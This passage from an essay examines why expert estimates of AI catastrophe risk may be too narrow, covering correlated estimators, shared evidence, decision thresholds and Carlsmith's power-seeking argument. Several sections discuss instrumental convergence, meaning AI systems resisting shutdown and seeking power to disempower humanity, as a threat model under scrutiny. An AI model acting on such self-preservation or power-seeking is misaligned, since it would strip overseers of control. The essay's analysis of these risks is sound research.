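| 0.1 | 6.9 | 10 | 16.8 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 3.5 | 4 | 9.1 | 16 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 2 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

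Twenty estimators with a correlation of 0.5 count as either 1.9 or 3.5 independent ones, depending on the formula. Both answers are valid because the formula for an average measures how accurate the combined estimate is, while the eigenvalue formula measures how varied the estimates are. Anyone who reports an effective number of estimators should say which formula they used.

The difference affects how to read the climate results. When Pennell and Reichler left in the models' common error, they found average correlations between pairs of models of roughly 0.2 to 0.6, depending on the quantity, and an effective number of three to four models. If every pair had a correlation of 0.5, the eigenvalue formula would give 3.6 for 24 models, in line with their result, but the formula for an average would give only 1.9.

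Squaring also makes negative correlations count as similarity. Two models with equal and opposite errors have a correlation of −1, and the eigenvalue formula counts them as one model because each error pattern can be worked out from the other. Yet their average would be exactly right. After Pennell and Reichler removed the common error, the remaining correlations were scattered on both sides of zero. Their figure of 7.5 therefore measures variety among the models, not the number of independent models behind the average.

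### When everyone has the same evidence

People who have never met can make the same errors because they have read the same things. In Broomell and Budescu's model, experts form opinions by weighing pieces of information, and the correlation between their opinions depends most on how closely those pieces are correlated with each other.

Dietrich and List (2004), in *A Model of Jury Decisions Where All Jurors Have the Same Evidence*, worked out how shared information affects a majority vote. They started from Condorcet's eighteenth-century jury theorem. Under that theorem, a big enough jury is almost certain to reach the right verdict if each juror has the same better-than-half chance of being right and the jurors' votes are independent once you know whether the defendant is guilty.

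Dietrich and List argued that real jurors' votes are not independent in this way. If you knew the defendant was guilty and ten jurors in a row voted to acquit, you would suspect that the evidence was misleading and expect the eleventh juror to acquit too. Under Condorcet's assumption, the first ten votes would not help you predict the eleventh.

In their model, the truth affects the evidence, and the evidence affects the votes. They imagine an ideal observer who interprets any body of evidence as well as possible, though even this observer gets the verdict wrong when the evidence is misleading, as when the wind blows an innocent person's hair to the scene of a crime. Each juror is more likely than not to agree with the ideal observer, and the jurors' mistakes in interpretation are independent. If q is the chance that the evidence points to the truth, and M is the chance that the majority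 agrees with the ideal observer, then

chance of a correct verdict = qM + (1 − q)(1 − M).

The last term covers juries that misread misleading evidence and so reach the right verdict by accident. As the jury grows, M approaches 1 and the chance of a correct verdict approaches q.

For example, suppose the evidence points to the truth 80 percent of the time and each juror interprets it correctly 60 percent of the time. The table compares this jury with one that fits Condorcet's assumptions, in which each juror is right 60 percent of the time.

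| Jurors | Correct verdict, independent votes | Correct verdict, shared evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 56% |
| 11 | 75% | 65% |
| 101 | 98% | 79% |
| No limit | 100% | 80% |

Extra jurors help at first because they correct one another's misreadings of the evidence, but after that only better evidence can help. If guilt and innocence were equally likely beforehand, and the evidence is misleading 20 percent of the time whether the defendant is guilty or innocent, a unanimous guilty verdict leaves a 20 percent chance that the defendant is innocent, however many jurors there are. A court that required 95 percent certainty could never convict on that evidence.

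Earlier researchers studied juries in which some members follow a leader or belong to a common school of thought. They found that as long as the votes were not too highly correlated, a larger jury still approached certainty, but more slowly. Shared evidence is a more serious limit because it keeps a jury from approaching certainty, however large it is.

The theorem covers yes-or-no votes, but most AI risk estimators give probabilities. A forecaster who says 80 percent may already have allowed for the chance that the evidence is misleading, so the theorem is no reason to think the 80 percent is wrong. The theorem does matter when many forecasters say 80 percent. Their agreement would justify a figure well above 80 percent if each had separate evidence, but little more than 80 percent if they all relied on the same evidence.

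### Each forecaster's own doubt

Correcting for dependence still leaves out what each person is unsure about. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, measured this using the first three waves of LEAP, with 339 experts. For many questions, the experts gave a central forecast and also the values they thought the outcome had a 25 percent chance of falling below and a 25 percent chance of exceeding. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to each expert's answers and pooled them, giving every expert equal weight. They then split the variance of the pooled distribution in two:

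total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' means.

Across all questions of this type, experts' own uncertainty accounted for 49 percent of the total variance and disagreement between experts for 51 percent. Looking only at the experts' central forecasts would therefore miss about half of the variance.

For one question, experts forecast the share of working hours in the United States that would involve help from generative AI in 2030. The median expert's central forecast was 18 percent, and the middle half of experts gave central forecasts between 9 and 30 percent. The median expert's own range was almost as wide, with a 25 percent chance that the share would be 9 percent or less and a 25 percent chance that it would be more than 28 percent. In the pooled distribution, the middle half of the probability ran from 7.3 to 34.6 percent. Experts' own uncertainty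 made up 53 percent of the variance on this question, compared with 41 percent on a question about the share of new drug sales in 2027 that would come from drugs discovered with AI.

These percentages depend on the shape of the fitted distributions, especially at the extremes, where the experts gave no answers. Murphy and colleagues also warn that a pooled distribution is not necessarily the most accurate forecast. The questions were about quantities such as working hours, whereas surveys about catastrophe ask for a probability and rarely ask how unsure people are of it.

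Some experts may have widened their own ranges because they suspect that the whole field is mistaken. Fully correcting the disagreement among experts for dependence and then adding all of their own uncertainty would count that suspicion twice. Ignoring both the dependence and the experts' uncertainty would leave the range too narrow, unless every expert was certain and their errors were independent.

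Close agreement can also hide a larger disagreement. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public about the American economy. The median person in every group expected annual growth of about 2.5 percent in 2030. The economists' forecasts were fairly tightly clustered, but they spread out when the economists were asked to assume rapid AI progress. The experts' disagreement about the long run came mostly from different views of how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less from different views of how soon it would arrive. The narrow spread of the headline forecasts was therefore a poor guide to how much the economists knew about a world with very capable AI.

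### The 2016 presidential election

The forecasts for the 2016 American presidential election are a rare case in which the assumed correlation made a visible difference and the outcome is known. Each state awards electoral votes, so several teams combined state polls to estimate the chance that Hillary Clinton would beat Donald Trump. They used much the same polls and found similar leads for Clinton, but their final probabilities ranged from about 71 percent, at the news site FiveThirtyEight, to 99 percent, at the Princeton Election Consortium. Drew Linzer's model, which combined nearly 1,400 state polls, was in between. Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?* reports that it gave Trump about a 12 percent chance.

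Combining polls averages out their many small errors only if those errors are independent (Quanta Magazine, 2016). If pollsters everywhere miss the same kind of voter, polls in many states will be wrong in the same direction.

Trump won Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin in 2016, and how likely that was depended heavily on whether the polling errors in the three states were correlated. According to Chance's *Epic Fail?*, FiveThirtyEight gave him a 23.0 percent chance in Pennsylvania, 21.1 percent in Michigan and 16.5 percent in Wisconsin on the morning of the election. If the errors had been independent, his chance of winning all three would have been the product of these figures, 0.8 percent, or 1 in 125. If they had been perfectly correlated, any error large enough to give him Wisconsin would also have given him the other two, so his chance of winning all three would have been 16.5 percent,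 or about 1 in 6.

FiveThirtyEight's model allowed for such errors. FiveThirtyEight said the model simulated polling errors across the country, regions and groups of voters, and treated results in the Midwestern states as highly correlated. Clinton's lead was fragile in these simulations because a single error could make her lose several states at once.

Sam Wang, who ran the Princeton forecast, assumed a shared error of less than one percentage point, compared with about four at FiveThirtyEight, according to Princeton Election Consortium's *Two ways to estimate primary outcomes without polls*. For a simplified calculation, suppose Clinton leads by 2.2 points in the polls and their shared error follows a bell curve. Her chance of really being ahead is 71 percent if the standard deviation is 4 points and 99 percent if it is 0.9 points. The day after the election, Wang (2016) wrote in *Looking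 ahead* that he had misjudged the shared error by a factor of five, and that this accounted for the gap between his 99 percent and the lower figures elsewhere.

The statistician Andrew Gelman made a related mistake on election night, when he and Pierre-Antoine Kremp were updating a forecast as early-voting tallies came in. Their model included correlations between states' polling errors but treated the errors in the early-voting estimates as independent. Gelman (2016) wrote that this was why their probabilities were wrongly close to 100 percent, and that the correlations between states may also have been too low.

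Trump's victory was 29 times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast as under Wang's, so it counts against Wang's 99 percent, though one election can't establish that FiveThirtyEight's 71 percent was right. The LSE USAPP blog points out that every forecast on a list kept by the *New York Times* gave Clinton at least a 70 percent chance. The forecasters disagreed about how wrong the polls might be, but they all relied on them, so the spread of their forecasts didn't protect them when the polls erred in the same direction.

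Quartz's *The polls didn't fail, we just chose to ignore the math* judged that the 2016 polling error was not particularly large by historical standards. Election forecasters can compare final polls with results going back decades, yet two experienced teams chose values for the shared error that differed about fivefold.

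## How can estimates from 1 to 99 percent still be too narrow?

Nobody on the *New York Times* list of 2016 election forecasts gave Clinton less than a 70 percent chance of winning, so most of the scale was empty. AI catastrophe estimates don't seem to have this problem. If they range from 1 to 99 percent, with others spread in between, somebody has already given almost every possible answer.

This objection treats a probability as if it were a temperature. If climate models project between 2 and 4°C of warming and the world warms by 5°C, measurements will show that their range was too narrow. But an AI catastrophe either happens by 2100 or it doesn't, and every estimate from 1 to 99 percent allows for both outcomes, so neither outcome could prove whether the range was wide enough.

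A probability already includes the estimator's own doubt. Suppose a forecaster thinks another year of study is equally likely to move her estimate to 1 percent or to 19 percent. Her estimate now should be 10 percent, the average of the two. She could add "plus or minus nine points" to show how far she expects her estimate to move, but her probability of catastrophe would still be 10 percent.

A range of probabilities reflects the conclusions that people have drawn from the evidence. It can leave out probabilities that would change a decision, it can cover too few kinds of disaster, and it doesn't show how much evidence anyone had.

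### Where the range stops

Risks of 1 percent and 0.001 percent are less than one percentage point apart, and many people would round both to "about zero", but the first is a thousand times larger. In log-odds, the difference between 1 percent and 0.001 percent is 6.9, which is larger than the difference between 50 percent and 1 percent (4.6).

The difference matters to anyone who has to compare a risk with a limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives examples of such limits from other industries. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear industry treats a member of the public's risk of death as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

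Suppose a government borrows the figure of 1 in 10,000 and lets an AI project go ahead only if the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is lower than that. Five advisers give estimates from 1 to 99 percent, all of which would block the project. A sixth estimates 0.001 percent, or 1 in 100,000, which would allow it.

| Adviser's estimate | Compared with the limit | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9,900 times the limit | Refuse |
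| 90% | 9,000 times | Refuse |
| 50% | 5,000 times | Refuse |
| 10% | 1,000 times | Refuse |
| 1% | 100 times | Refuse |
| 0.001% | One-tenth of the limit | Allow |

The first five advisers disagree by 98 percentage points but would all make the same decision. The sixth seems to agree closely with the adviser who said 1 percent, but is the only one who would let the project proceed. If the evidence can support the sixth estimate, the original range was too narrow for this decision. At the top of the scale, changing Yampolskiy's figure from 99 to 99.99 percent wouldn't affect the decision, because both are far above any limit a government might set.

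The example depends on the limit and the period it covers. The nuclear limit is annual, and a 1 percent risk by 2100, spread evenly over 74 years, is about 1.4 in 10,000 a year. That is just above the limit, and an estimate of 0.7 percent would fall below it. But the nuclear limit concerns one person's death, and a catastrophe would kill hundreds of millions. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* compares such risks with British radiation policy, which does not accept a yearly risk above one in a million of killing about five people. It argues that a consistent policy would require the yearly risk of killing everyone to be far below 10⁻¹⁵, or one in a thousand trillion. Under a limit like that, even the sixth adviser's estimate would be much too high.

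*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of the AI companies it assessed stated how much risk it would tolerate in terms of both severity and probability. OpenAI, for example, defined severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but did not make clear how likely such harm could be before the company would hold back.

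Individuals do seem to have limits on the risk they will accept. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 111 American national security practitioners, conducted between April and July 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 percent thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached or passed the limit they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. The researchers recruited through professional networks and warn that people who worry about AI policy may be over-represented. The public may be stricter. The University of Queensland (2026) reports that 94 percent of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the risk of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight.

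### How low can an estimate go?

Anyone can write down a very small number, but it is harder to justify one. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that when an expert calculates a tiny risk, the result is the risk on the assumption that the argument is sound. The argument may contain a flaw, so the full risk is

(chance the argument is sound × risk if it is sound) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed).

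Suppose the sixth adviser has an argument that puts the risk at one in a billion, and would say 1 percent without it. Almost all of the remaining risk then comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound. The adviser needs to be more than 99 percent sure of the argument to get below 0.01 percent, and 99.9 percent sure to get down to 0.001 percent. That is a lot of confidence to have in an argument about machines that nobody has built yet. The requirement is less demanding for someone who would have said 0.01 percent without the argument, but that person has to explain the lower starting point.

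The way people are asked for a probability can also keep low answers out of a range. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) notes that below 1 percent, where percentages need decimals, a frequency such as "5 in 100,000" may be more useful. The organisers of the XPT asked 912 college graduates for the percentage chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median answer was 2 percent. In a follow-up survey, they gave people from the same sample examples of unlikely events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to complete "1 in X". The median answer was 1 in 30 million, which is 600,000 times lower.

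The examples may account for part of that drop, since reading about lightning gets people thinking in odds of one in hundreds of thousands. Experts who already had a view would probably change their answers less. Even so, the result suggests that some people who answer 1 or 2 percent may just mean "very unlikely".

A well-known objection to taking such small numbers seriously, called Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities matter whenever the harm is large enough, they could rule out almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that the objection doesn't apply to AI, because people's probabilities for disaster are far from tiny. This reply works for the first five advisers' estimates but not for the sixth's.

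The bottom of the range also matters less for some decisions than for others. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) calculated how much a planner acting for all humanity should pay to reduce the risk of extinction, and found that large spending on AI safety is worthwhile even if the risk is low. Two different estimates could therefore lead a government to the same decision about funding safety research but opposite decisions about permitting a project.

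### Disasters the question doesn't count

An estimate covers only the outcomes in the question. The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP question, for example, counts only catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. A forecaster could answer 1 percent and still expect humanity to lose control of its future, as long as most people survive.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen without an AI rebellion or a sudden jump in what AI can do. The argument begins with why economies, governments and cultures now serve people reasonably well. People influence them on purpose, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, which gives people influence even when they aren't trying to use it. In the United States, workers' pay has stayed at around 60 percent of national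 income for over a century, and much of that money comes back as consumer spending.

If AI does the work more cheaply, most of the money no longer goes to workers, and they lose much of their influence as consumers. Firms that keep people in charge lose business to firms that don't. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what its citizens want. Companies that gain from the change can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it harder for people to protect their economic position through politics.

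Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways this could end. In "relative" disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less say over what the economy is for. In "absolute" disempowerment, they struggle to afford land, energy and food because AI systems can put those resources to more profitable use. The LEAP question would not count relative disempowerment, or absolute disempowerment if the resulting deaths came slowly enough.

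In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" risk, in which a very powerful AI system causes one abrupt disaster, with "accumulative" risk. In the accumulative case, many smaller harms, such as manipulation, cyberattacks, surveillance and the loss of trust in institutions, weaken society until a triggering event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The collapse might well kill a tenth of humanity, so the LEAP question could count it, but forecasters who picture only a sudden takeover would leave it out. It might also be unclear whether AI had caused the deaths if the trigger was a war or a financial crisis that a healthier society would have survived.

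Some questions cover more than extinction. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers about extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the median answer as 5 percent and the mean as 16.2 percent, from 1,321 responses. MIT Sloan describes a study that defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm. The experts thought that 18 of 24 AI risks each had a greater than 10 percent chance of causing one if nobody acted to reduce them. Individuals' estimates can also be broader, or just vaguer. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes Amodei as giving a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

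The Forecasting Research Institute found that changing the question can change how much people disagree. In 2023 it brought together 11 people who were sceptical about AI risk and 11 who were concerned about it. After eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 was 0.12 percent, and the concerned group's was 20 percent. The institute also asked about extinction, a major fall in population or very low self-reported well-being over the next thousand years. The medians were then 30 and 40 percent. This question covered a longer period as well as more outcomes, so the results don't show how much each change affected the estimates. Even the broader question would not count a future in which humanity had lost control but people said they were happy.

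### Reasons for safety that estimates leave out

An estimate can also omit things that would prevent a disaster. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that the scenarios in both Kulveit and colleagues and Kasirzadeh contain only feedback that makes matters worse. In those scenarios, society moves towards catastrophe without serious opposition, although people have often fought over new technologies and changed how societies use them. Jedlička borrows the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door that people decide whether to walk through.

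Jedlička's main point is that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. A widely shared fear of losing control to AI could instead help prevent that loss, by leading to protests, laws and refusals to use the technology. Similarly, some of LEAP's forecasters expected smaller AI disasters to bring in protective rules before a larger one could kill a tenth of humanity.

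The complaint is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who directly ask whether people would notice the process and organise to stop it. They answer that people might fail, because the companies and states that benefit from AI would be gaining the power to resist them. But this is an argument about which side would win, and a forecaster who accepts it without considering how the people opposing the process might succeed will give too high a figure. Social conflict also might not make the world safer. Jedlička thinks reactions to the expected arrival of very advanced AI could themselves be among the worst disruptions.

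The sceptics in the 2023 study also doubted catastrophe because they expected the world to change slowly. Some thought that AI would need strong physical abilities as well as mental ones to do severe damage, or that a long tail of jobs would still require people. A chain of probabilities such as Carlsmith's accounts for these obstacles only if the estimator thinks of them when choosing the numbers. Questions about AI-caused deaths also leave out disasters that AI prevents. If AI helped to stop a pandemic that would have killed a tenth of humanity, the world would be safer, but the chance of an AI catastrophe would be unchanged.

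The estimates would rise if they included the missing outcomes and fall if they included the missing protections, so the range could be too narrow at both ends.

### The same number from different amounts of evidence

Two people can both estimate 25 percent when one has a great deal of evidence and the other has almost none. Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wants estimators to show this difference. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) starts with a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

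Suppose you have seen three faces of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The one star you know of supports a confidence of 1/6 that the next roll will show a star, which Lohn calls "belief". At most four faces can have stars, so the "plausibility" of a star is 4/6. If you have to give a single probability, you might say 1/3, because one of the three faces you have seen has a star.

Lohn writes this state of knowledge as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die they are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. Belief is the first number, and plausibility is the first plus the third. He calculates the probability from the first two alone:

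probability = certainty for ÷ (certainty for + certainty against).

The same calculation works for AI catastrophe. The table shows the die, two of Lohn's ways to reach 25 percent, and one of his possible readings of the two groups in the 2023 study. The groups' median estimates at the start of the study were 0.1 and 25 percent.

| | Certainty for | Certainty against | Ignorance | Probability | Plausibility |
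|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Die with three unseen faces | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.5 | 33% | 67% |
| 25 percent, no ignorance | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| 25 percent, almost total ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 99.7% |
| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% | 50% |
| Concerned group | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% | 99.9% |

In the last two rows, both groups see equally little evidence that a catastrophe will happen. Their probabilities differ by a factor of 250 because the sceptics think they have much better evidence that it won't. Lohn offers this only as a mathematical possibility. He thinks the groups' stated reasons suggest that their beliefs really did differ, but nobody asked them the questions that would settle it.

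The formula for probability assumes that the unseen faces resemble the seen ones. Someone else might give each unseen face an even chance of having a star, which makes the probability of rolling a star 5/12, or 42 percent. The same assumption would leave the well-informed person's estimate at 25 percent but raise the nearly ignorant person's to 50 percent. The nearly ignorant person's estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how they habitually fill in what they don't know. If many estimators share the same habit, their answers can agree closely even when none of them knows much.

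Defenders of ordinary probability reply that ignorance shows up in how far a person's estimate would move on learning something new. Suppose two people estimate a risk by counting past cases. One has seen 1 disaster in 4 cases and the other has seen 250 in 1,000, so both say 25 percent. If the next case is a disaster, the first person's estimate rises to 40 percent and the second's to 25.1 percent. A list that records only "25 percent" twice omits this difference, which an official would need to know to decide whether to wait for more evidence.

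Lohn proposes that we keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. He admits that the answers would still be attempts to put numbers on the unknowable, and might even be less accurate than probabilities, because analysts have had more practice with those. There are also competing rules for combining several people's answers, and they can give strange results.

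### Can anything count against the charge?

A critic can call any range too narrow, even one from 0.001 to 99.999 percent. An objection that applies to every possible range provides no information about AI risk in particular, so a critic should have to say what would prove the objection wrong.

A critic who thinks the range stops too soon has to name a decision and a limit on the acceptable risk. The complaint fails if the limit is inside the range. For example, an official willing to accept a 20 percent risk will get different answers from the advisers at 10 and 50 percent, which is enough to show that the decision is in dispute. The complaint also fails if nobody can argue for a risk below the limit while allowing for possible flaws in the argument. The effect of the answer format is easier to test. Researchers could ask experts for both a percentage and a "1 in X" figure, with the same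 examples each time. If the medians matched, the format would not explain the lack of very low answers.

A critic who thinks the question leaves out important outcomes should ask the same people a narrow and a broad version of it, with the same end date. If the answers are close, the omission is minor. The existing figures can't be compared this way, because they come from different people and only one of the questions had a date. The 2023 survey of researchers, which included disempowerment and gave no date, produced a figure of 5 percent. That lies between the LEAP experts' medians for mass death by 2100, which were 2 percent under slow progress and 10 percent under rapid progress. To test whether forecasters overlook protections, a survey could have half of them first write down how governments and the public might respond. If their estimates are no lower than the other half's, the other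 half had probably allowed for those responses already.

The charge of hidden ignorance is the hardest to test. It would be wrong about someone who has strong evidence on both sides and hardly changes their estimate in response to relevant new evidence, but a stubborn person would hardly change theirs either. In the 2023 study, the sceptics' median moved from 0.10 to 0.12 percent and the concerned group's from 25 to 20 percent after eight weeks of reading and argument, which is consistent with both well-grounded confidence and stubbornness. Researchers would also need to track how the same people revise their forecasts on short-range questions, where those who ignore new evidence should soon have a poor record.

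## Which arguments, models and data do AI risk estimators share?

The shared sources of AI risk estimates can be traced, much as Kuma and colleagues did for climate models, because writers cite the arguments they rely on and often reuse steps from someone else's calculation. The record is incomplete, since many people who give a figure never explain it. Among those who do, a few sources keep coming up.

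### The argument behind many estimates

Steve Omohundro (2008) and Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that certain intermediate goals would help an intelligent agent (a system that pursues goals by acting on the world) achieve almost any final goal. The agent will usually do better if it keeps running, keeps the same final goal and gains more resources. Even a robot that only has to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence.

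The misaligned-agent argument holds that developers may fail to give an AI the goals they intended. A misaligned AI would have a reason to seek power and resist correction, and if it were capable enough, it might permanently take control from humanity.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) calls instrumental convergence the most common reason for believing that a misaligned AI might disempower humanity. The paper also lists arguments that don't use the idea, including one by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell from 2021. The economists Growiec and Prettner give instrumental convergence as one of their reasons for expecting advanced AI to seek power.

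Estimators have also reused the chain of probabilities from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021). *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, an essay written for a forecasting contest in 2022, describes a search for models that set out the steps to catastrophe and gave a probability for each. The search covered two online forums where people discuss AI risk at length and found eleven models: Carlsmith's and ten reviews of it that kept essentially the same structure. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) also matches its claims one by one to his premises. The search thus found one family of AI risk models, compared with the 14 families of climate models that Kuma and colleagues found, but it covered only two websites and people have since built other models.

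### How much of the shared premise is established?

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) distinguishes three claims that are easy to confuse. The weakest is that power would help an agent achieve a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that many agents would pursue power. The strongest, which the argument for catastrophe needs, is that they would pursue enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad notes that he has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An AI might likewise find power useful without being willing to do anything to get it.

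Carlsmith had answered a similar objection by arguing that people's restraint depends on how much they would have to give up to gain power. Few people devote their lives to building a billion-dollar company, but most would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar cheque. The disagreement therefore depends on how easily an AI could gain power and how much weight it would give to everything else.

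Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to settle part of the question mathematically in 2021. In their model, shutdown leads to a single outcome, while staying on keeps many outcomes available. Most ways of rearranging an agent's values among the outcomes therefore favour staying on. Thorstad replies by replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. The same counting method implies that most agents would choose to go there. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that all these states are much alike, then counting the available outcomes is of little help in predicting what it will do.

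Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a more limited version of the premise that artificial agents will seek power by default. He uses a general model of choice to show that power is useful for most goals, but that you often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing its final goals. The premise is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents that have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

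The weakest claim, that agents can discover that resources are useful, has some experimental support. Carlsmith describes an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The agents were rewarded only for staying hidden or for seeing the other team, yet they learned to seize the blocks and ramps and lock them in place. This result falls far short of showing that AI agents would disempower humanity.

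These distinctions can disappear when one paper cites another. Growiec and Prettner write that an advanced AI with any open-ended goal will also pursue self-preservation and resources. They cite Tarsney in support, although he concluded that the premise might have "limited predictive utility".

### One structure, thirteen answers

Carlsmith's first four premises run from the feasibility of powerful planning systems by 2070 to power-seeking that causes more than $1 trillion of damage. He gave 40 percent to the fifth, that some of this power-seeking will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, and 95 percent to the sixth, that this would be an existential catastrophe. Multiplying the probabilities of all six premises gives 5.1 percent. When he tried high and low values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 percent. By May 2022, his estimate had risen above 10 percent.

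Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Carlsmith worked, asked outsiders to review a draft. Twelve agreed to publish their comments, which he collected in *Reviews of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), adding some that arrived after that year. The table gives their probabilities in percent, each conditional on the earlier premises being true.

| | Feasible by 2070 | Strong incentives | Safe systems much harder | Over $1 trillion of damage | Humanity disempowered | Existential catastrophe | Overall |
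|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorstad | 75 | 20 | 0.1 | 30 | 0.5 | 98 | 0.00002 |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99 | 50 | none given | over 80 | far below 1 | far below 0.1 | below 0.001 |
| Garfinkel | 30 | 80 | 15 | 50 | 30 | 75 | 0.4 |
| Aschenbrenner | 25 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 20 | 50 | 0.5 |
| Wallace | 10 | 80 | 30 | 95 | 75 | none given | 2 |
| Anonymous 1 | 90 | 50 | 80 | 10 | 90 | 70 | 2 |
| Tarsney | 55 | 80 | 50 | 40 | 50 | 80 | 3.5 |
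| Carlsmith | 65 | 80 | 40 | 65 | 40 | 95 | 5 |
| Nanda | 65 | 50 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 98 | 9 |
| Levinstein | 75 | 65 | 65 | 80 | 50 | 90 | 12 |
| Lifland | 65 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 80 | 95 | 30 |
| Kokotajlo | 77 | 90 | 75 | 90 | 95 | 98 | 65 |
| Soares | 85 | none given | 95 | see last step | see last step | 95 for the last three steps together | over 77 |

The highest and lowest totals differ by a factor of more than three million, though Anonymous 2 may have misread some of the premises. Two answers from Thorstad, the philosopher who criticises instrumental convergence, account for most of the gap between his total and the others. If he had given 40 percent for both the third and fifth premises, as Carlsmith did, his total would have been 0.7 percent.

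All this disagreement takes place within one set of steps, so it doesn't test whether the steps are the right ones. Carlsmith calls estimates based on his six premises lower bounds, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe without all of them being true. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He thought such cases would add a percentage point or two. The premises also exclude catastrophes in which people use AI to seize power, and those that AI causes without seeking power.

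Some reviewers tried to allow for the omissions. Lifland gave 30 percent for the chain but 35 to 40 percent for any existential catastrophe involving AI. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to 44 percent, below his overall estimate of 65 percent. But comparing only the products leaves out the same routes to catastrophe for every reviewer.

An estimate can also depend on how many premises the argument has. Carlsmith warns that people may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise pulls the total down. Someone who cautiously gives every premise 90 percent ends up at 73 percent after three premises and 53 percent after six. Soares objects that the argument for survival should be the one with many premises, because many things might have to go right.

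In 2023, the forecasting company Good Judgment put the same premises to 21 superforecasters, whose combined estimate was 1 percent. They were more confident than Carlsmith that the systems would be feasible, that there would be strong incentives to build them and that safe versions would be much harder to build. But they put the probability that serious damage would lead to the disempowerment of humanity at only 5 percent, against his 40. These much larger disagreements about individual premises partly cancel out in the overall estimates, which are 1 percent for the superforecasters and 5 percent for Carlsmith.

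### What changes when the structure does

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne start from the reasons humanity might survive. In their model, catastrophe happens only if four barriers all fail: technical obstacles that keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, a ban on the research, harmless goals in any powerful AI, and people's ability to detect and disable dangerous systems. Grossi shows in *What are the odds?* (2025) how much the estimated risk depends on how these barriers are related.

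If you know nothing about the four barriers and give each a 50 percent chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of catastrophe is one-half to the fourth power, or 6.25 percent. But the best way to oversee powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI has the right goals. Grossi therefore assumes that half of the methods of oversight disappear once the third barrier has failed. Oversight then fails 75 percent of the time, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 9.4 percent. A similar allowance for the overlap between oversight and a ban brings it to 10.4 percent.

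The model may also have left out barriers that nobody has thought of. Adding one barrier with a 50 percent chance of failing would halve the original estimate to 3.1 percent, and adding four would reduce it to 0.39 percent. Grossi admits that treating possibilities as equally likely when we know nothing about them is controversial. Even so, the results range from 0.39 to 10.4 percent without any new evidence about AI.

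### Mixing answers at random

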